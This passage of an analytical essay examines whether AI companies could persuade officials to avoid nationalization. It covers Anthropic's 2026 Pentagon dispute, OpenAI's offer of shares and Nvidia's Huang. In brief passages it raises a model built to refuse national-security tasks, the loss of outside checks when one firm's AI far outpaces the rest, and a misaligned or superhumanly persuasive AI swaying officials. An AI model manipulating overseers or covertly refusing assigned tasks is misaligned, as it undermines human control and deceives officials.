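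Supporters of a takeover can also try again after each failure, so the firm has to block every attempt. If it has a 65 percent chance of blocking each one, as in the illustration with ten officials, and the attempts are independent, it has a 42 percent chance of blocking two in a row and a 28 percent chance of blocking three. A firm that can prevent one rushed decision during a crisis may still lose its independence over several years. But the delay could be valuable if the crisis passed and officials lost interest.

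### If one firm were far ahead

A firm with a much better AI than anyone else might not face effective opposition. Ajeya Cotra, who writes about AI risk on the blog Planned Obsolescence, explains that the leading companies are now within a few months of one another, so people can use one company's AI to check or defend against another's. But if AI begins to speed up AI research enormously, she says, a lead of a few months could become a huge difference in capability. If research became ten times faster, a three-month lead would be worth 30 months of progress at the earlier pace.

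In the worst case, no other AI would be strong enough to protect people from the leading firm's AI. Cotra imagines a situation in which "we might be forced to rely entirely on Claude to protect ourselves from Claude." Officials could no longer get a useful second opinion from a rival's model. An efficient market for power also requires others to push back, and they might do so too late.

The most worrying version of the argument requires this condition, but the condition may not be enough. Larger models have so far brought only modest gains in persuasion, so a firm that was years ahead in science or programming might be only a little better than others at persuading people. It might also have less need to persuade them, because it could rely more on force or on the government's dependence. Cotra thinks such a company could perhaps develop weapons that threatened the US military, or that the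 government could come to depend on it completely.

A large lead would also give the government its best reason to take the company over. Officials who tolerate several evenly matched AI firms might not tolerate one that was becoming more powerful than the state. The firm would have to convince them before they understood how far ahead it was, or hide its lead. Hiding it would be difficult if the firm had to share new models with the government before releasing them, though it could still keep its best system for internal use.

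Cotra points out that keeping several companies equally advanced has a drawback, because a close race leaves them less time to make their systems safe. She thinks it more promising to require companies to sell outsiders any model they use internally, and to train their models to obey the law rather than the company, with a third party checking the training. 80,000 Hours suggests giving Congress and auditors access to the most capable systems when a wider release would be unsafe. Officials could then use the firm's own most persuasive model to look for weaknesses in its case, though the firm might still have the computing power to run many more copies.

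## What argument achieved in disputes between AI companies and Washington

Since late 2025, three American technology companies have argued with Washington over high-stakes issues. Anthropic wanted to limit how the military could use its models, OpenAI had to respond to talk of public ownership, and the chipmaker Nvidia wanted to sell to China. None faced outright nationalization, but they dealt with some of the people who would decide whether to nationalize an AI company, including the president, the defense secretary and members of Congress.

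### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Anthropic was already a trusted supplier when its quarrel with the Pentagon began. Defense and intelligence agencies had used its model Claude since 2024. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) recounts that the Pentagon gave the company a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting and awarded it an agreement worth up to $200 million in July 2025. That fall, the two sides began discussing whether to put Claude on GenAI.mil, the military's AI platform. The Pentagon wanted Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses." Anthropic gave up most of them but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

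From December to early March, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, exchanged emails and draft contract language with Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. Amodei argued, largely on technical grounds, that Claude could not yet wage autonomous warfare reliably and that AI made possible kinds of surveillance that existing law had not anticipated. He said the limits came from Anthropic's knowledge of how its models fail, and that the company was not second-guessing the military. He also made his case publicly in a long essay in January and a New York Times interview in February.

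On February 24 Amodei met the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, who called Claude's capabilities "exquisite" and Anthropic's concerns "understandable." But he said other vendors had never raised such concerns and "would never hold any veto power" over the department. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to agree. If it refused, the Pentagon would label it a supply chain risk, a designation that lets the government exclude a company as a possible source of spying or sabotage. Or the Pentagon might use the DPA to make Anthropic supply Claude without the restrictions.

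Anthropic refused. About an hour before the deadline, Trump told every federal agency to stop using its technology. Hegseth then announced that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic, but said the company would keep serving the Pentagon for up to six months, according to Wiley Connect's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*.

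Hegseth's reply suggests that he understood Anthropic's argument and rejected it anyway. He objected to letting a supplier decide what the military could do, though he didn't dispute that the company's concerns were reasonable. A better argument about Claude's reliability would not have answered that objection. A more skilled negotiator might have found terms that left the final say with the Pentagon, but then Anthropic would have given up what it was arguing for. Nationalization would make the same problem harder, because the dispute would be entirely about who controls the firm.

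The government did not carry out its threat to use the DPA. It pushed the company away instead of commandeering its technology, probably in part because Hegseth had other suppliers. The Pentagon might be less willing to do without a firm whose model was far better than any other.

Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had applied the label under two different laws. The courts disagreed.

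| | Trial court, San Francisco | Appeals court, Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Law behind the label | A military procurement statute | The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Ruling | For Anthropic, August 27 | For the Pentagon, 2–1, September 25 |
| Did officials unlawfully punish Anthropic for its views? | Yes | No |
| Practical result | Blocks the government-wide ban and the order to contractors | Lets the Pentagon remove Claude and bar it from defense work |

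In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin found that the government's entire rationale was in a four-page memo, which officials wrote after taking two of the three actions it was supposed to justify. She also thought the threat to use the Defense Production Act undercut the government's case, because officials had treated Anthropic as essential to national security days before the Pentagon called the company a danger.

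The Washington judges gave the Pentagon more benefit of the doubt. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department "reasonably feared" Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design to stop it from performing national-security tasks (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supports the Pentagon's position, had objected to Lin's ruling on similar grounds. He argued that she gave too little weight to the military's uncertainty when an essential supplier reserves control over lawful uses of its technology (Thayer, 2026, *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*).

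In the San Francisco case, no one disputed that Anthropic had no access to Claude once the model was running on a national-security system, so the company could not have slanted its answers after that point. But Katsas was concerned with what a developer might build into the model. If that suspicion is enough to justify removing a model, a firm that hopes to influence officials through an AI adviser could lose that influence before anyone had found a slanted memo.

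Anthropic also had respected allies who might sway officials more than a company can. Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists supporting briefs from retired senior officers, former national-security officials, 149 former judges, trade associations, Catholic theologians, and employees of OpenAI and Google. On April 8 the Washington court accepted most of these briefs and, in the same order, refused to suspend the label while the case continued. It weighed the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judicial interference in how the Pentagon obtained AI during an active military conflict. A firm resisting a takeover in wartime could expect similar caution from judges, although losing the whole company would be far more harmful than losing contracts.

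The dispute was still unresolved in late November. On October 13, Anthropic had asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to agree, because it has reversed rulings that favored the executive branch in three major cases since 2018.

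Anthropic's best protection so far has been the law. Its emails did not persuade the Pentagon to accept the two limits, but Lin's ruling lifted the ban across the rest of the government. That protection was slow and incomplete. Lin's final ruling came six months after the ban, and Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the company estimates its lost business at billions of dollars.

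The quality of Anthropic's models may have helped too, since officials who had publicly called the company a threat apparently still wanted to use them. Right after the ban, the Pentagon was still pursuing a contract and told the company that the two sides were "very close." In August, according to Lin, the government was discussing how to work with Anthropic on Mythos.

### OpenAI's offer of shares

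In early June 2026, Trump began talking about giving the American public a stake in AI companies. IANS's *Trump to Meet AI CEOs, Plans Public Wealth Sharing* (2026) reports that he planned to discuss sharing the industry's wealth with 12 to 15 leading executives. The idea surprised some of the companies, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump blindsided some AI companies with government equity talk*. His administration had already taken stakes in Intel and IBM, but *Trump eyes public stake in $850bn OpenAI as Sanders wants 50%* (Stan, 2026) noted that no legal mechanism existed for the AI plan.

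OpenAI may have responded with an offer of shares. A few weeks later, on July 2, The Irish Times' *OpenAI proposes handing Trump administration 5% stake* (2026) reported that the company was in early talks about giving the government 5 percent of its stock. Sam Altman had argued that a financial stake was the best way for the public to share in the gains from AI. OpenAI's most recent funding round had valued it at $852 billion, which made 5 percent worth about $42.6 billion.

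Mike Masnick, editor of the technology blog Techdirt, saw less generosity in the plan. Techdirt's *The Party That Screams About The Evils Of Socialism Wants To Nationalize* (2026) describes it as Trump demanding a cut in return for not attacking the companies, and quotes a CNBC report that OpenAI was trying to defuse political pressure. On either account, OpenAI was mainly bargaining, because it was offering the government something valuable as well as a reason to think differently about ownership.

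It might have been a good bargain for OpenAI. Bernie Sanders wanted the public to own half of each large AI company, and half of OpenAI would have been worth $426 billion at the same valuation. Giving up a tenth of that would be cheap if it made the larger transfer much less likely. But none of the reports mentions a promise from the government in return. A 5 percent shareholder can't normally control a company, but the government would also influence when OpenAI could release its models and who could use them. It could also seek more shares later.

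OpenAI may have had more to do with the idea than the events of June suggest. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Proposes Handing Over Up To 5% Stake To US Government* reports that the company had spent more than a year talking to White House officials about donating between 1 and 5 percent of its equity to a public wealth fund. If Trump took the idea from those talks, it would be a considerable success for argument, because OpenAI had persuaded a president to think of public ownership as a small gift of shares. But Trump had already acquired stakes in other companies for the government and didn't need OpenAI to suggest it.

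If OpenAI did promote the idea, its rivals had reason to be annoyed. Once one company offers a 5 percent public stake, the others have to explain why they won't. An argument that protects one firm from a takeover can therefore make partial public ownership seem normal for the whole industry.

There was no sign of a completed deal by early December. The pledges six companies made to the White House that fall covered audits and safety controls, not shares. Political pressure and the value of the shares explain OpenAI's offer better than Altman's argument does, though the long talks beforehand may have influenced its form.

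### Jensen Huang and the White House

Nvidia makes AI chips and is not a frontier AI firm, but its chief executive, Jensen Huang, had the kind of access to President Trump that such a firm would want. Huang had long argued that export bans would push Chinese customers toward Chinese chipmakers. In December 2025 his lobbying won permission to sell H200 chips in China, but Trump also announced that the government would receive 25 percent of the revenue.

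By May 11, the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, according to licensing records that Lau and colleagues describe. The approvals included 150,000 chips for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba, both of which are now on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies. But the shipments stalled, so persuading the man who could change the policy did little for Nvidia's sales.

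In late October, the New York Times reported that US intelligence officials had concluded that Alice Huang was a Chinese intelligence asset with a close relationship to Jensen Huang. She was a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that bought large numbers of Nvidia chips. Jensen Huang later testified that he had not believed she was an asset and had never given her confidential information. He resigned on November 12, as Nvidia's board reportedly prepared to remove him.

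On November 17 the board said it did not intend to bring Huang back. Six days later it reinstated him, after pressure from Trump and Vice President JD Vance. *Jensen Huang hearing* (Mollman and Feldman, 2026) reports that Trump called Huang twice while he was out of the job, and that Vance offered to have administration officials reassure the board about his return.

Huang's relationship with Trump probably helped save his career, but by then the White House was lobbying Nvidia. A president had influenced who ran one of the world's most valuable private businesses without buying a share or signing an order. An executive who depends on a powerful friend in government gives that friend some control over the company. The White House helped restore Nvidia's chief executive, and a president who can do that may also be able to push one out, as the White House considers doing in *AI 2027*.

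Access to Trump did not protect Nvidia from the rest of the government. On November 16, while Huang was out, the Commerce Department issued an interim rule to stop advanced chips from reaching China by indirect routes. Members of Congress from both parties pushed for new investigations and for stricter export controls in the year-end defense bill. House lawmakers questioned Huang behind closed doors for more than 11 hours on December 1, and he appeared before the Senate Banking Committee two days later.

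Tim Scott, the committee's chairman and a member of Trump's party, said in his opening remarks that if advanced chips were going to China, "that door must be slammed shut" (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). Another Republican, Pete Ricketts, questioned Huang's credibility and called for subpoenas of Nvidia's directors. The committee authorized a subpoena for Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick in case he does not appear voluntarily on December 17.

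At the hearing, Huang acknowledged for the first time that smugglers had taken Nvidia's advanced chips to China, according to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026). He maintained that the company had complied with export controls.

*An Edit of Jensen Huang Testimony* (Decoding Fox News, 2026) includes an exchange between Huang and Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat. Gallego told Huang that spies influence their targets as well as gather information, and Huang had been seeing Alice Huang while he was lobbying Congress. Huang's case for selling chips to China was no weaker in December than a year earlier, but senators had a new reason to wonder where it came from. This problem applies to any persuasive source. A firm whose AI had helped persuade officials could face similar doubts if people later learned that the AI was misaligned or that someone had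 tampered with it.

### Election spending

AI companies and their investors have also tried to influence Washington through elections, with limited success. AI and crypto groups together put about $250 million into the 2026 elections. OpenAI reportedly offered the government shares worth about 170 times that amount.

None of the reports on these three disputes credits campaign money with changing the result. The experiment with congressional offices found that donations can help people get meetings, but Amodei, Altman and Huang could already get them. Spending might still buy goodwill that never becomes public, or make a legislator hesitate before sponsoring a bill. Either effect would be hard to detect.

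### Warnings that invite state control

AI companies have sometimes given officials reasons to take control of them. When Anthropic announced in April that Mythos was too dangerous to release to the public, it was also telling the government that a private company had a powerful hacking tool. One person with knowledge of the discussions told reporters that the announcement led administration officials to talk more about using the Defense Production Act. By then, several senators had proposed that federal agencies study "potential nationalization" of AI, and Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Palantir's chief executive, Alex Karp, had spoken publicly about the possibility.

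Officials may believe a company's warnings about its own product more readily than its arguments for being left alone. They expect it to oppose a takeover whatever the facts, but not to call its own model dangerous. If a company gives such a warning and adds that it can manage the danger better than the government could, officials may believe only the warning, which would make a takeover more likely.

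Many people dismiss these warnings as advertising, and an official who does the same won't be alarmed. But it would be awkward for a firm to rely on that to calm officials, because it would have to hope they did not believe what it said about its most important product.

Asking for regulation hasn't brought it quickly either. In mid-September, PBS News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) described inaction by Trump and Congress despite increasingly urgent warnings from the industry. The White House accord followed about two weeks later, but its commitments were voluntary. This slowness might reassure a firm trying to prevent nationalization, since it would also hinder anyone trying to pass a law to take the firm over. It would protect the firm less against an order that the president could sign alone.

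### Whether AI did any of the persuading

No report on these disputes describes an AI persuading an official. Amodei wrote to Michael and met Hegseth, Huang cultivated Trump, and OpenAI's representatives talked to the White House. The companies' staff may well have used AI to research or draft what they said, which would be unremarkable in 2026 and might leave no public trace. Claude was in use at the Pentagon during its dispute with Anthropic, and the government worried about what the model might refuse to do, but neither side appears to have suggested that Claude argued for Anthropic.

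A superhumanly persuasive AI might have helped most in the negotiations over Anthropic's contract. If the two sides were "very close" after the ban, better wording might have produced an agreement, and the AI could have tried thousands of versions. It is less clear what it could have told Hegseth about veto power to change his mind, or how it could have persuaded senators to disregard Alice Huang.

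These cases may still make persuasion look weaker than it is, because reporters and courts get involved when private talks fail. If a company had talked an official out of a plan to restrict it, with or without an AI's help, the public might never have heard of the plan.
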